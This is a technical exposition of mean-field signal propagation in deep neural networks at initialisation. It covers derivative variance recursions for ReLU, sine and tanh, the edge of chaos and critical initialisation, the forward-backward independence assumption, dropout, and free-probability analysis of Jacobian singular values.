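H′ = H − ggᵀ/q + ggᵀ/q = H

The signal variance also stays the same. Lesser and Chowdhury note that q′ is proportional to q because of how ReLU responds to scaling, and here the constant of proportionality is 1.

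We can derive the result for H without splitting anything. ReLU keeps the neurons with positive z. Reversing the signs of z, zₐ and zₖ together leaves the product zₐzₖ unchanged, so its average is the same over the positive half as over all the neurons. ReLU therefore halves the sum, and the factor σw² = 2 cancels this. The argument also holds with biases, although q then grows by σb² at each layer.

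With He initialisation in every layer, H therefore stays at 2/N₀ times the identity, in agreement with Favaro and colleagues.

### A sine network

With a sine activation, the derivatives change from layer to layer, and every average has a closed form. This example assumes σw² = 1, no biases, an input of length 1 and first-layer weights of variance 1, so at the first layer q = 1, g = x and H is the identity matrix.

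The squares of the sine and cosine of z are (1 − cos 2z)/2 and (1 + cos 2z)/2, and the mean of cos 2z is e^(−2q). Therefore

q′ = (1 − e^(−2q))/2

χ = (1 + e^(−2q))/2

dq′/dq = e^(−2q)

The recursion for the radial variance simplifies to h′ = χh − 2e^(−2q)γ². Starting from the first pre-activations and applying three sine layers gives these values:

| Pre-activations | q | χ to the next layer | Tangential variance | γ | Radial variance h |
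|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.568 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.432 | 0.711 | 0.568 | 0.135 | 0.297 |
| Layer 3 | 0.289 | 0.780 | 0.403 | 0.057 | 0.196 |
| Output | 0.220 | | 0.315 | 0.032 | 0.149 |

The tangential variance falls to 0.568 × 0.711 × 0.780, or about 0.315 times its first-layer value. A typical tangential derivative is therefore about 0.56 times as large at the output as at the first layer.

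The radial variance falls much faster than the tangential variance at first. Without biases, the radial derivative at layer 1 is z, so the remainder that χ multiplies is zero. Neurons with large z, whose radial derivatives are also large, tend to lie where the sine is flatter. At layer 2, 14% of the radial variance comes from a change in the length of the pre-activation vector and 86% from a change in its direction. The next two layers multiply the radial variance by 0.66 and 0.76, close to the tangential factors of 0.711 and 0.780.

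The closed form of the sine kernel confirms the value of χ. For two inputs of equal length, K′ = e^(−q) sinh K. The slope of K′ with respect to K at K = q is e^(−q) cosh q = (1 + e^(−2q))/2.

The factors move towards 1 as q shrinks, and the next section asks whether their product still goes to zero as depth increases.

### The same factor from the backward pass

Schoenholz and colleagues obtained χ in the other direction, by following errors from the output back towards the input. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the output with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i. Backpropagation gives

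δᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ δⱼ

where j runs over the neurons of the next layer. Suppose that the backward pass uses a fresh copy of the weights Wⱼᵢ, independent of everything else in this formula. The mean square of δᵢ is then E[φ′(z)²] · (σw²/N) times the sum of the mean squares of the δⱼ. Summing over the N neurons i gives the factor χ for the squared length of the error vector. Schoenholz and colleagues state the result per neuron, and so their formula also contains the ratio of the two layers' widths.

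The calculation assumes that the weights W are independent of the derivatives δⱼ. This is not strictly true, because the forward pass uses the same W to compute the next layer's pre-activations, and δⱼ depends on the activation function's slope at those pre-activations. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) makes the same assumption.

Even so, Schoenholz and colleagues found that gradients in networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons grew or shrank from layer to layer at about the predicted rate. According to *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), researchers widely used the assumption as an approximation before anyone proved that it gives exact gradient covariances in the infinite-width limit.

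### Why fresh copies usually work

A short calculation shows why the assumption does so little harm. Let s be the vector of activations entering a layer, and let Ws be what the weight matrix makes of it. The forward pass reveals how W acts on s. For Gaussian weights, it reveals nothing about how W acts on the N − 1 directions perpendicular to s, where W is as good as new. The error δ at the next layer depends on W only through Ws, so

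Wᵀδ = ((Ws)·δ/‖s‖²) s + (a product with fresh weights, perpendicular to s)

Only the first term differs from what a fresh copy would give, and its effect depends on the inner product of Ws and δ. If δ is scaled so that its entries, like those of Ws, stay of order 1 as the width N grows, this inner product is a sum of N products of order 1. If the signs of these products are effectively random, the sum is of order √N, and the first term's share of the squared length of Wᵀδ vanishes as N grows. If the products tend to have the same sign, the sum is of order N and the first term matters at any width.

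Which of these two cases applies depends on the output weights. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs II* (2020) gives a simple sufficient condition: the output weights are drawn with mean zero, independently of all other parameters, and are used nowhere else in the network. Then δ is a sum of terms each proportional to an output weight, so its inner product with Ws averages to zero. The standard fully connected network satisfies this condition.

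Yang also gives an example in which the assumption fails. The second hidden layer squares its pre-activations, and the output is the plain average of the results. The activations s entering this layer are all 1, and its weights W have variance 1/N. Up to scaling, the error at the second layer is 2Ws, twice the pre-activations. If the backward pass used an independent copy of W, each entry of the error one layer down would have mean 0 and mean square 4. The actual entries have mean 2 and mean square 8. If random output weights with mean 0 and variance 1 replace the plain average, the mean returns to 0 and the mean square to 4.

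Yang proves that the assumption holds under this condition for a wide range of architectures, if the activation functions and their slopes grow no faster than a polynomial. The result applies to averages over a layer's neurons, such as the mean squared error signal or the covariance between the error signals at two inputs. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for the neural tangent kernel using free probability, a theory of large random matrices. According to the batch normalisation work, an earlier version of Yang's proof did not cover its networks because the derivative of batch normalisation is singular at zero, although simulations agreed with the calculation.

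For orthogonal weights, Hayase (2020), in *Almost Sure Asymptotic Freeness of Neural Network Jacobian with Orthogonal Weights*, calls forward-backward independence a "false assumption" and replaces it with a symmetry argument. A random rotation has the same distribution after a further rotation, so one can insert an extra random rotation next to the weight matrix. The proof assumes that this leaves the slopes unchanged, but the slopes depend on that weight matrix, so the step does not hold exactly as written. It does hold if the extra rotation acts before the weight matrix and leaves the incoming vector s unchanged, because Ws and all the slopes then stay the same. Hayase also shows that with orthogonal weights, a wide layer's pre-activations are still approximately Gaussian and q follows the same recursion. The recursion for H carries over too, since an orthogonal matrix preserves the inner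 products from which H is computed.

### Where fresh copies give the wrong answer

Even in a standard network, the assumption fails for the radial derivative with respect to the input. A backward calculation that uses fresh copies at every layer gives the derivative the same variance in every input direction. In the sine network that variance is 0.315, which is correct for the tangential directions but more than twice the correct radial value of 0.149.

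Without biases, the derivative along an input of length 1 is the inner product of the first layer's pre-activations with the error at that layer. This kind of inner product was negligible above as a share of a squared length made up of N directions, but here it is the whole derivative. Using the true first-layer weights and fresh copies everywhere else gives 0.165, which is closer but still wrong. Yang's rules have a matching restriction, in that they apply to the first layer's pre-activations but not to the input, whose dimension stays fixed.

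The error hardly affects the average over directions when there are 784 inputs. With two inputs, however, the correct average in the sine network is 0.232, while fresh copies still give 0.315.

The forward recursion gives both the tangential and the radial variance correctly. It carries the derivatives through the same matrices as the signal and never uses a transpose, so it has no second use of W to account for.

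### The calculation as an algorithm

For one non-zero input x with N₀ coordinates, the calculation tracks the signal variance q, the radial covariance γ, the tangential variance τ and the radial variance h.

1. Start with q = σw²‖x‖²/N₀ + σb², γ = σw²‖x‖/N₀, and τ = h = σw²/N₀.
2. For a Gaussian z with mean zero and variance q, compute four averages: A = σw² E[φ(z)²], χ = σw² E[φ′(z)²], B = σw² E[φ(z)φ′(z)z]/q and C = σw² E[φ′(z)²z²]/q.
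3. Replace h by χ(h − γ²/q) + Cγ²/q. Do this first, because it needs the old values of γ and q.
4. Replace τ by χτ, γ by Bγ, and q by A + σb².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each hidden layer.

At the end, H has eigenvalue h in the direction of x and τ in every perpendicular direction, so H = τI + (h − τ)xxᵀ/‖x‖², where I is the identity.

All four averages are one-dimensional integrals, and none involves a second derivative of φ, so the method works for ReLU as well as for smooth functions. For tanh, the averages have no simple closed form, but numerical integration is enough. If the input is zero and there are no biases, q is zero and the formulas don't apply because they divide by q. In that case, the rule for a smooth φ with φ(0) = 0 is H′ = σw²φ′(0)²H.

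The square activation φ(z) = z² is a convenient test for an implementation. Starting from q = γ = τ = h = 1 with σw² = 1, one layer should give τ = 4 and h = 12, the values from the previous section. Critical ReLU should leave τ and h unchanged.

The same steps apply when different neurons in a layer have different activation functions. Lesser and Chowdhury study networks in which each neuron draws its activation function at random from two candidates and keeps it. In a wide layer, q′, both susceptibilities and C are then weighted averages of their values for the two functions. Giving every neuron the average of the two functions is not equivalent, because squaring a sum produces cross terms. For example, with σw² = 1, a layer in which half the neurons use sine and half use cosine has χ = ½ for any q. If every neuron uses (sin z + cos z)/2 instead, χ is ¼.

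Splitting also works for the covariance between derivatives at two different inputs. Each derivative splits into a combination of u and v plus a remainder independent of both, and the averages are two-dimensional integrals.

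## When do the derivatives vanish, explode or persist as depth grows?

Each layer multiplies the variance of a tangential derivative by χ. If χ = 0.9 in every layer, 100 layers reduce the variance to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of its initial value. If χ = 1.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000. The typical size of the derivative scales as the square root of the variance, so it shrinks to about half a per cent of its first-layer value when χ = 0.9 and grows about 117-fold when χ = 1.1.

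### The signal variance settles first

The factor χ depends on the signal variance q, which also changes from layer to layer. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied where q ends up. They looked for a value q* that a layer leaves unchanged:

q* = σw² E[φ(z)²] + σb², where z has variance q*

For tanh with a positive bias variance, q has one fixed point, q*, and approaches it from any starting point. Without biases, q shrinks to zero if σw² is at most 1 and settles at a positive value if σw² is larger. In Poole and colleagues' experiments, q often came close to q* within four layers.

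The recursion for q is simpler with ReLU because it is linear: q′ = (σw²/2)q + σb². If σw² is below 2, q converges to σb²/(1 − σw²/2). If σw² is above 2, q grows without limit.

Once q has settled, χ is the same in every layer, and the variance of the derivatives shrinks or grows exponentially with depth unless χ is exactly 1. Schoenholz and colleagues express the rate as a depth scale, ξ = 1/|ln χ|, the number of layers over which the variance changes by a factor of e. ξ is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99.

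### Why χ also decides whether inputs merge or separate

Take two inputs of the same length, and let c be the correlation between a neuron's pre-activations at the two. With q settled, we can write these pre-activations as u = √q z₁ and v = √q(cz₁ + √(1 − c²) z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The next layer's correlation is then

c′ = (σw² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σb²)/q

Only v depends on c, so differentiating the average gives

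√q E[φ(u)φ′(v)(z₁ − cz₂/√(1 − c²))]

Gaussian integration by parts lets us drop a factor z₁ or z₂ if we differentiate the rest of the product with respect to it. The terms containing φ″ cancel, which leaves the slope quoted in the previous section:

dc′/dc = σw² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]

Call it χ(c), so that χ(1) is the layer factor χ.

Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself. If χ is below 1, which Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, nearly identical inputs become more alike at every layer. If χ is above 1, the chaotic phase, they move apart until their correlation reaches a lower value c*, which does not depend on their initial correlation. Biases raise correlations because every input receives the same ones, while large weights and the nonlinearity lower them. Correlations settle more slowly than q, typically over about 20 layers in the tanh networks of Poole and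 colleagues.

In the ordered phase, 1 − c eventually falls like χᴸ, at the same rate as the variance of the derivatives. In the chaotic phase the rates differ, because the variance is multiplied by χ per layer and the gap between c and c* is eventually multiplied by χ(c*). Combette and colleagues give a chaotic example, a sine network with σw² = 2 and no biases, which is close to SIREN, a published initialisation for sine networks. The formulas for the sine activation give q* = 0.797 and χ = 1.203, so the variance of the derivatives grows by a factor of about a hundred million over 100 layers. The correlation between two inputs falls towards c* = 0, and is eventually multiplied by 0.90 per layer.

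### Nearly constant or endlessly rough

An ordered network with biases computes nearly the same output for every input, though that output varies between draws of the weights. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) plots the outputs of ordered tanh and ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons over a square of inputs, and the surfaces are almost flat.

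In a chaotic tanh network the slopes grow exponentially with depth, but the variance of the outputs stays at q*, so the function must repeatedly rise and fall. The distance over which it changes by about its own size shrinks as χ^(−L/2), or by a factor of about 10,000 over 100 layers in the sine example. Hayou and colleagues conclude that at infinite width and depth the function is discontinuous everywhere.

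Poole and colleagues followed a circle of inputs through such networks. A chaotic layer lengthens the curve by a factor of √χ on average and, as magnification would, straightens it, dividing the squared curvature inherited from the layer below by χ. But because φ is nonlinear, every layer also adds new curvature. The curvature therefore levels off at a positive value while the length keeps growing, and the curve becomes tangled.

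In a ReLU network without biases, the derivatives can explode without chaos. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant only rescales the function, so the correlation between the outputs for two inputs doesn't depend on σw². Above σw² = 2 the derivatives explode, but the outputs explode at the same rate, so the function is no rougher relative to its size.

### Where the edge of chaos lies

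The edge of chaos is the set of variances for which χ = 1 once q has settled. For ReLU, χ = σw²/2, so σw² must be 2. Then q′ = q + σb², and q stays bounded only if σb² = 0. That leaves the single point (σw², σb²) = (2, 0), which is He initialisation. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) uses a looser definition that counts σw² = 2 with any bias variance as a critical line, since the derivatives persist all along it. But when σb² > 0, q grows at every layer and the shared biases make the outputs for different inputs more and more alike.

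For tanh the edge is a curve. Write V(q) = E[φ(z)²] and P(q) = E[φ′(z)²] for a Gaussian z with variance q. Setting χ = 1 fixes σw², and the equation for q* then fixes σb², which gives the formulas Caesar uses:

σw² = 1/P(q*)

σb² = q* − V(q*)/P(q*)

Each value of q* gives one point on the curve. At q* = 0, tanh acts as a straight line of slope 1, so the curve starts at (1, 0). For any smooth φ with φ(0) = 0 and a non-zero slope there, the curve starts at σw² = 1/φ′(0)², which is π/4 for erf.

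For the sine activation, the critical point has the closed form σw² = 1 + tanh q* and σb² = q* − tanh q*. To find the critical point for a chosen bias variance, Hayou and colleagues start from q = 0 and repeatedly replace q by σb² + V(q)/P(q) until q stops changing. For sine with σb² = 0.05, this gives q* ≈ 0.55 and σw² ≈ 1.50.

The effect of a common initialisation scheme therefore depends on the activation function. For a bias-free tanh network, LeCun initialisation (σw² = 1) sits at the endpoint of the critical line, and He initialisation (σw² = 2) lies in the chaotic phase. With PyTorch's default (σw² = 1/3), the factor χ tends to 1/3, so 20 layers shrink the variance of the derivatives by a factor of billions.

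Doshi and colleagues checked the position of the edge in networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons. They measured χ near the output from the mean squared size of the partial Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's pre-activations with respect to an earlier layer's. The measured boundaries agreed closely with the infinite-width formulas, but the edge moves noticeably in narrow networks.

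### Constant on the line, decaying at its endpoint

On the edge, the derivatives keep their size only if χ reaches 1 fast enough.

On the tanh or sine line with a positive bias variance, q approaches q* exponentially, so the difference between χ and 1 also shrinks exponentially and the product of the layer factors tends to a positive constant. In the sine network above, with σb² = 0.05 and the input scaled so that q = 1 at the first layer, the first four factors are 0.85, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.99, and the product levels off at about 0.75.

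At the endpoint, q* is zero and q gets there slowly. For small z, tanh z ≈ z − z³/3, so tanh² z ≈ z² − 2z⁴/3. The mean of z⁴ is 3q², and with σw² = 1 the recursion becomes

q′ ≈ q − 2q²

Taking reciprocals, 1/q grows by about 2 per layer, so q ≈ 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers. The squared slope of tanh is about 1 − 2z², which gives

χ ≈ 1 − 2q ≈ 1 − 1/ℓ

Each factor is (ℓ − 1)/ℓ, so the product from ℓ = 2 to L telescopes to 1/L. The mean squared size of J therefore falls like 1/L, and a typical derivative like 1/√L. The formula χᴸ for the mean squared singular value does not show this decay because it is derived for a q that has already settled.

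The sine network in the previous section, with σw² = 1 and no biases, is at this endpoint. Its tangential variance goes to zero, falling to 0.127 of its first-layer value after 10 sine layers and about 0.015 after 100. These values are well below the 0.75 on the line, but the decay is much slower than the exponential decay off the line.

Doshi and colleagues treat the general case with two coefficients. If q′ ≈ q − aq² and χ ≈ 1 − dq near the endpoint, then q ≈ 1/(aℓ) and the mean squared size of J falls like L^(−d/a). The coefficients are both 2 for tanh, and they are equal for every smooth odd φ whose cubic term bends it towards the axis, so the exponent d/a is 1 for all these functions. For critical ReLU, q does not change and the exponent is 0. Doshi and colleagues estimated the exponents for erf and ReLU from the slopes of log-log plots, and the estimates agreed excellently with the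 theory. Combette and colleagues also measured the 1/L decay, in sine networks with 256 layers of 256 neurons. With Gaussian weights, the measurements stopped matching the theory once the depth was comparable to the width, but with orthogonal weights they matched throughout.

The signal variance also falls like 1/L at the endpoint. The derivatives therefore keep a fixed size relative to the outputs, and the function shrinks without becoming smoother or rougher.

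### How derivatives at different inputs decorrelate

On the rest of the line, the derivatives at each input keep their size, but the derivatives at two different inputs become unrelated. The simplest case is a direction t perpendicular to both x and x′, which requires at least three input coordinates. A small step along t from either input changes neither its length nor its inner product with the other input, to first order. The two derivatives along t are therefore independent of the pre-activations u and v, and their covariance G follows

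G′ = σw² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] G = χ(c) G

Each additional layer multiplies the variance of each derivative by χ, so it multiplies their correlation by χ(c)/χ. The correlation starts at 1 because both derivatives equal the same combination of weights at the first layer. Its value at later layers depends on how fast c approaches 1.

For a smooth φ on the edge, let ε = 1 − c. Caesar expands the correlation map to second order:

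ε′ ≈ ε − κε², with κ = ½σw² q* E[φ″(z)²]

Here 1/ε grows by about κ per layer, so ε ≈ 1/(κℓ), whatever its initial value. The slope of the map is χ(c) ≈ 1 − 2κε ≈ 1 − 2/ℓ, where κ cancels. The product of these factors over L layers falls like L^(−2), and so does the correlation between the derivatives.

ReLU follows a different power because of its kink. Two inputs at an angle θ in a hidden layer have pre-activations of opposite signs at a fraction θ/π of the neurons, and there one of the two slopes is zero. With σw² = 2 this gives χ(c) = 1 − θ/π exactly. Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, gives the corresponding expansion of the correlation map:

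ε′ ≈ ε − sε^(3/2), with s = 2√2/(3π)

The solution is ε ≈ 4/(s²ℓ²) = 9π²/(2ℓ²). Hayou and colleagues proved this rate. It gives θ ≈ √(2ε) ≈ 3π/ℓ, so the factor χ(c) is about 1 − 3/ℓ, and the correlation between the derivatives falls like L^(−3).

Iterating the exact ReLU formulas from two perpendicular inputs shows how early the difference appears:

| Hidden layers | Correlation of outputs | Correlation of derivatives |
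|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

As the depth L grows, the outputs at two inputs become nearly equal, while the slopes there keep their full size and become uncorrelated. The function must therefore be close to a constant with small, fine ripples. For smooth activations on the critical line, the ripples' height and width both shrink like 1/√L. For ReLU they shrink like 1/L, and after 100 layers the outputs at two perpendicular inputs typically differ by less than a tenth of their size.

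At the smooth endpoint, for a φ such as tanh, the slopes don't decorrelate in this way. With φ′(z) ≈ 1 − z², the average E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is 1 − 2q to first order for any c, the same as for identical inputs. The ratio χ(c)/χ therefore differs from 1 only by terms of order q², or 1/ℓ², and the product of these ratios over the layers converges to a positive constant. Combette and colleagues find the same behaviour for whole Jacobians, with the overlap between the Jacobians at two inputs falling like 1/L, as their mean squared size does.

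The same ratio covers the two phases. Here is how the cases compare for inputs of equal length:

| Setting | Variance of derivatives | Correlation of outputs, c | Correlation of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase, with biases | Falls exponentially | 1 − c falls exponentially | Tends to a positive constant |
| Smooth edge, with biases | Tends to a constant | 1 − c ≈ 1/(κL) | Falls like L^(−2) |
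| Smooth endpoint, odd φ | Falls like 1/L | Limit depends on the inputs | Tends to a positive constant |
| ReLU at (2, 0) | Constant | 1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2L²) | Falls like L^(−3) |
| Chaotic phase (tanh or sine) | Grows exponentially | Tends to c* below 1 | Falls exponentially |

In practice, behaviour along the line changes gradually as the endpoint approaches. For the sine activation, κ = ½q* tanh q*. The expansion predicts that ε takes about 14 layers to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 at q* = 0.55, and about 400 layers at q* = 0.1, much closer to the endpoint. The drawback of a small q* is that the network is nearly linear, since small pre-activations stay on the straight part of φ.

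### What the activation function must satisfy at zero

Input correlations survive at the endpoint only if φ″(0) = 0. Combette and colleagues prove this by expanding φ around zero. Scale φ so that φ′(0) = 1. For two inputs of equal length, their expansion reduces to

c′ ≈ c + ¼φ″(0)² q(1 − c)(1 − 2c)

The correction to the correlation c vanishes at c = 1 and c = ½. It raises c below ½ and lowers it between ½ and 1, so the correlation between any two distinct inputs drifts towards ½. The drift per layer is proportional to q, which falls like 1/ℓ. Its sum over layers diverges, so c approaches ½ as depth grows, whatever its initial value. If φ″(0) = 0, as for tanh and sine, the remaining corrections are of order 1/ℓ² per layer. Their sum is finite, so c tends to a limit that still depends on the inputs.

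Preserving input correlations and preserving the size of J are separate requirements. Combette and colleagues simulated networks with the activation sin z + ½ sin² z, which has φ″(0) = 1 and φ‴(0) = −1, and found that correlations collapsed whatever their initial value. But for this function the coefficient d in χ ≈ 1 − dq is −(φ‴(0) + φ″(0)²) = 0, so the mean squared size of J tends to a constant in the infinite-width limit. An activation that preserves input correlations at the endpoint has φ″(0) = 0, and the mean squared size of J then falls like 1/L.

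Bias-free tanh and sine networks with σw² below 1 also preserve correlations in principle, because they shrink the signal exponentially and the remaining layers soon become almost linear. Combette and colleagues treat this as a third phase, separate from the ordered one. This phase is of little use in a deep network, because the signal in their simulations became too small for floating-point arithmetic after a few dozen layers.

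### Dropout removes the edge

Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. If each activation survives with probability ρ, dropout affects a single input in the same way as raising the weight variance to σw²/ρ, and a smaller σw² can offset it. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the effect on pairs is more serious, because two passes of the same input with different random selections no longer agree. As a result, c = 1 no longer maps to itself, and the depth scale for correlations stays finite for every choice of σw² and σb².

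Fernandez Sarmiento calculated the finite depth scale that dropout produces. Suppose dropout adds a small amount h at each layer to ε, which is one minus the correlation between two inputs. On the edge of chaos with a smooth activation, ε settles where the decrease per layer, κε², equals h. The slope of the map there is about 1 − 2√(κh), so the depth scale is about 1/(2√(κh)). For ReLU, the depth scale grows only like h^(−1/3) as h shrinks. Dropping just 1% of the activations in a bias-free ReLU network with He initialisation gives a depth scale of about six layers.

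## How are the Jacobian's singular values spread?

On the edge of chaos, the mean squared singular value of J can stay at 1 while most of the singular values are far from 1. For example, in a ten-layer network with no activation function, J is a product of ten square Gaussian matrices. With σw² = 1 and infinite width, the mean squared singular value is exactly 1, but the largest singular value is 5.3, only about 15% exceed 1, and half are below 0.033. Backpropagation through this network preserves the length of an error in a random direction, but it shrinks an error along any singular direction in that lower half to a thirtieth of its length or less.

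The imbalance arises because a Gaussian matrix preserves the length of any one direction but does not keep perpendicular directions perpendicular. If we remove from the image of the k-th direction its components along the earlier images, about 1 − k/N of its squared length remains. Over L layers, this makes the k-th largest squared singular value roughly (1 − k/N)ᴸ. The median squared singular value is therefore about 2⁻ᴸ, and a few large values keep the mean at 1. Orthogonal matrices do keep perpendicular directions perpendicular, so every singular value of a linear network with orthogonal weights is 1.

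When the network has an activation function, J also contains the diagonal slope matrices D, and the spread of its singular values depends on how these matrices combine with the weights. As in Pennington and colleagues' work, the network below has N inputs and N outputs, and each layer is a weight matrix followed by its slope matrix.

### Matrices in general position

The singular values of two matrices do not determine those of their product. Suppose each matrix doubles half the directions and maps the other half to zero. If both double the same directions, the product has singular values 4 and 0. If each maps to zero the directions that the other doubles, the product is zero. A random rotation between the two matrices rules out both extremes because it puts the directions doubled by one in general position relative to those doubled by the other.

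Free independence, or freeness, is the exact form of this idea. Its definition uses tr, the trace divided by N, which is the average eigenvalue. A and B are free if tr is zero for every product that alternates between polynomials in A and polynomials in B, where each polynomial itself has tr equal to zero. Large random matrices usually satisfy this condition only in the limit of infinite size, a property called asymptotic freeness.

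The definition is enough to calculate with. Let a = tr(A) and b = tr(B). Since A − a and B − b both have tr equal to zero, tr[(A − a)(B − b)] = 0, and multiplying out gives tr(AB) = ab. The same substitution in ABAB gives

tr(ABAB) = b² tr(A²) + a² tr(B²) − a²b²

Now define the relative variance of a matrix as V[A] = tr(A²)/a² − 1, the variance of its eigenvalues divided by their squared mean. Dividing the last equation by a²b² leaves a simple rule, which Combette and colleagues use throughout their analysis:

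V[AB] = V[A] + V[B]

The relative variance of a product of L independent random numbers, each with relative variance v, is (1 + v)ᴸ − 1, which grows exponentially with L. For v = 1 and L = 10, it is 1,023. For a product of ten free matrices with v = 1, it is only 10, because the rotations keep mixing stretched directions with shrunken ones.

### The spread grows linearly with depth

The squared singular values of J are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. A trace does not change when we move a factor from one end of a product to the other, so we can peel off one layer at a time. Each layer then contributes two factors, WᵀW and D². If they are all free and q has settled,

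V[JJᵀ] = L (V[WᵀW] + V[D²])

For orthogonal weights, WᵀW is a multiple of the identity and its relative variance is 0. For square Gaussian weights, the squared singular values have mean σw² and mean square 2σw⁴, so the relative variance is 1. The slopes contribute

V[D²] = E[φ′(z)⁴]/E[φ′(z)²]² − 1

The slopes of ReLU are only ever 0 or 1. The same is true of hard-tanh, which equals z between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. If a fraction p of the neurons have slope 1, both averages equal p, and V[D²] = 1/p − 1 = (1 − p)/p. At criticality the mean is 1, so the relative variance is simply the variance of the squared singular values:

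Gaussian weights: L/p

Orthogonal weights: L(1 − p)/p

For a linear network, p = 1 and the variances are L and 0. For ReLU, p = ½ and the variances are 2L and L.

### The S-transform

To find the full distribution, not just its variance, Pennington and colleagues used the S-transform, a function computed from a matrix's eigenvalue distribution. The S-transform of a product of free matrices is the product of their S-transforms.

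Its construction takes three steps. Collect the moments mₖ = tr(Aᵏ) in the series M(z) = m₁/z + m₂/z² + …. Invert this function, so that z(u) is the value of z at which M equals u. Then set

S(u) = (1 + u)/(u z(u))

For slopes of 0 and 1, every moment of D² equals p. The series is therefore M = p/(z − 1), its inverse is z(u) = 1 + p/u, and S(u) = (1 + u)/(p + u). Orthogonal weights have S(u) = 1/σw², and Gaussian weights have S(u) = 1/(σw²(1 + u)).

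Now multiply the two transforms for one layer, raise the result to the power L, and set σw² = 1/p for criticality. Solving the definition of S for z(u) gives

Gaussian: z(u) = (1 + u)(1 + u/p)ᴸ/u

Orthogonal: z(u) = (1 + u)¹⁻ᴸ(1 + u/p)ᴸ/u

These functions determine the distribution completely. For small u, z(u) equals m₁/u + m₂/m₁ plus terms that vanish with u. In the Gaussian case the expansion starts with 1/u + 1 + L/p, so m₁ = 1, m₂ = 1 + L/p, and the variance is L/p, as before.

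The largest squared singular value is the minimum of z(u) over positive u, because M(z) falls steadily as z increases from the edge of the distribution to infinity. In the Gaussian linear case, z(u) = (1 + u)ᴸ⁺¹/u, which is smallest at u = 1/L, where it equals (L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹/Lᴸ. For ten layers this is 11¹¹/10¹⁰, or about 28.5, and its square root is the 5.3 quoted above.

The same minimisation gives the other entries for ten layers at criticality:

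| Network | Variance of squared singular values | Largest squared singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, Gaussian | 10 | 28.5 |
| ReLU, orthogonal | 10 | 25.8 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | 20 | 54.4 |
| Hard-tanh with q* = 0.1, orthogonal | 0.016 | 1.016 |
| Hard-tanh with q* = 0.1, Gaussian | 10.02 | 28.6 |

For deep Gaussian networks the largest squared singular value is close to eL/p, where e ≈ 2.718. The largest singular value itself therefore grows like √L. (The discussion in Pennington and colleagues describes it as growing linearly, but their formulas give linear growth for its square.)

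The full histogram comes from solving z(u) = λ for complex u. The density at λ is the absolute value of the imaginary part of u, divided by πλ. Pennington and colleagues compared such curves with simulated networks of width 1,000 and found excellent agreement.

### Why ReLU cannot reach isometry

Critical ReLU keeps the mean squared singular value at exactly 1 at every depth, but it cannot bring the individual values close to 1. Half the slopes in each layer are zero, so even a single layer removes half the directions. At least half the singular values of J are therefore exactly zero, and the squares of the others must average 2 or more to keep the mean at 1. Orthogonal weights help little because the directions are lost in D. The table shows that the singular values of an orthogonal ReLU network are about as badly spread as those of a Gaussian linear one.

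Nor is there any setting left to adjust, since the fraction of active ReLU neurons is ½ for every signal variance.

Hard-tanh does have such a setting. Its p is the probability that a pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, erf(1/√(2q*)). Moving along the critical line towards its endpoint shrinks q* and brings p as close to 1 as desired. With orthogonal weights, the variance L(1 − p)/p can then be made small at any given depth L. Pennington and colleagues conclude that isometry is achievable up to depth L if p is about 1 − 1/L. That requires q* ≈ 0.15 for 100 layers and q* ≈ 0.07 for 10,000, so the required q* falls very slowly with depth.

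The same adjustment barely helps with Gaussian weights. It removes the slopes' contribution to the relative variance, but each weight matrix still adds 1.

### Limiting distributions at large depth

If q* stays fixed, the spread of the singular values in an orthogonal hard-tanh network still grows with depth. In *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) found that if q* instead shrinks just fast enough to hold the variance of the squared singular values at a constant v, the whole distribution converges to a fixed shape as the depth goes to infinity. The shape depends on the activation function only through how its squared slopes approach 1, and common activation functions fall into two classes.

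One class contains functions that are straight near zero and have slope 0 elsewhere, such as hard-tanh and a ReLU shifted so that its kink lies below zero. To hold the variance at v, set 1/p = 1 + v/L. The S-transform of J becomes

[1 + uv/(L(1 + u))]⁻ᴸ → exp(−uv/(1 + u))

For v = ¼, three quarters of the singular values equal e^(1/8) ≈ 1.13. The rest lie between 0 and 0.82, with a density that rises without bound near zero. Each layer deletes a fraction 1 − p of the directions, so L layers together delete or disturb at most a fraction L(1 − p), which tends to v. In all other directions, every slope is 1 and the weights magnify the signal by σw at every layer, which is why these directions share the same singular value.

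The other class contains smooth functions such as erf and a smoothed ReLU, for which the S-transform tends to exp(−uv). Here every neuron shrinks the signal slightly, instead of a few neurons blocking it. For v = ¼, the singular values fill the range from 0.57 to 1.56, with no spike. The difference between the two classes resembles that between the Poisson distribution, which describes the sum of many rare large effects, and the normal distribution, which describes the sum of many small ones.

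Simulated orthogonal networks of width 1,000 and up to 128 layers approached both predicted shapes. Networks with erf converged much more slowly than those with the smoothed ReLU, and the authors had to solve their equations for depths up to 8,192 layers to show erf reaching the limit.

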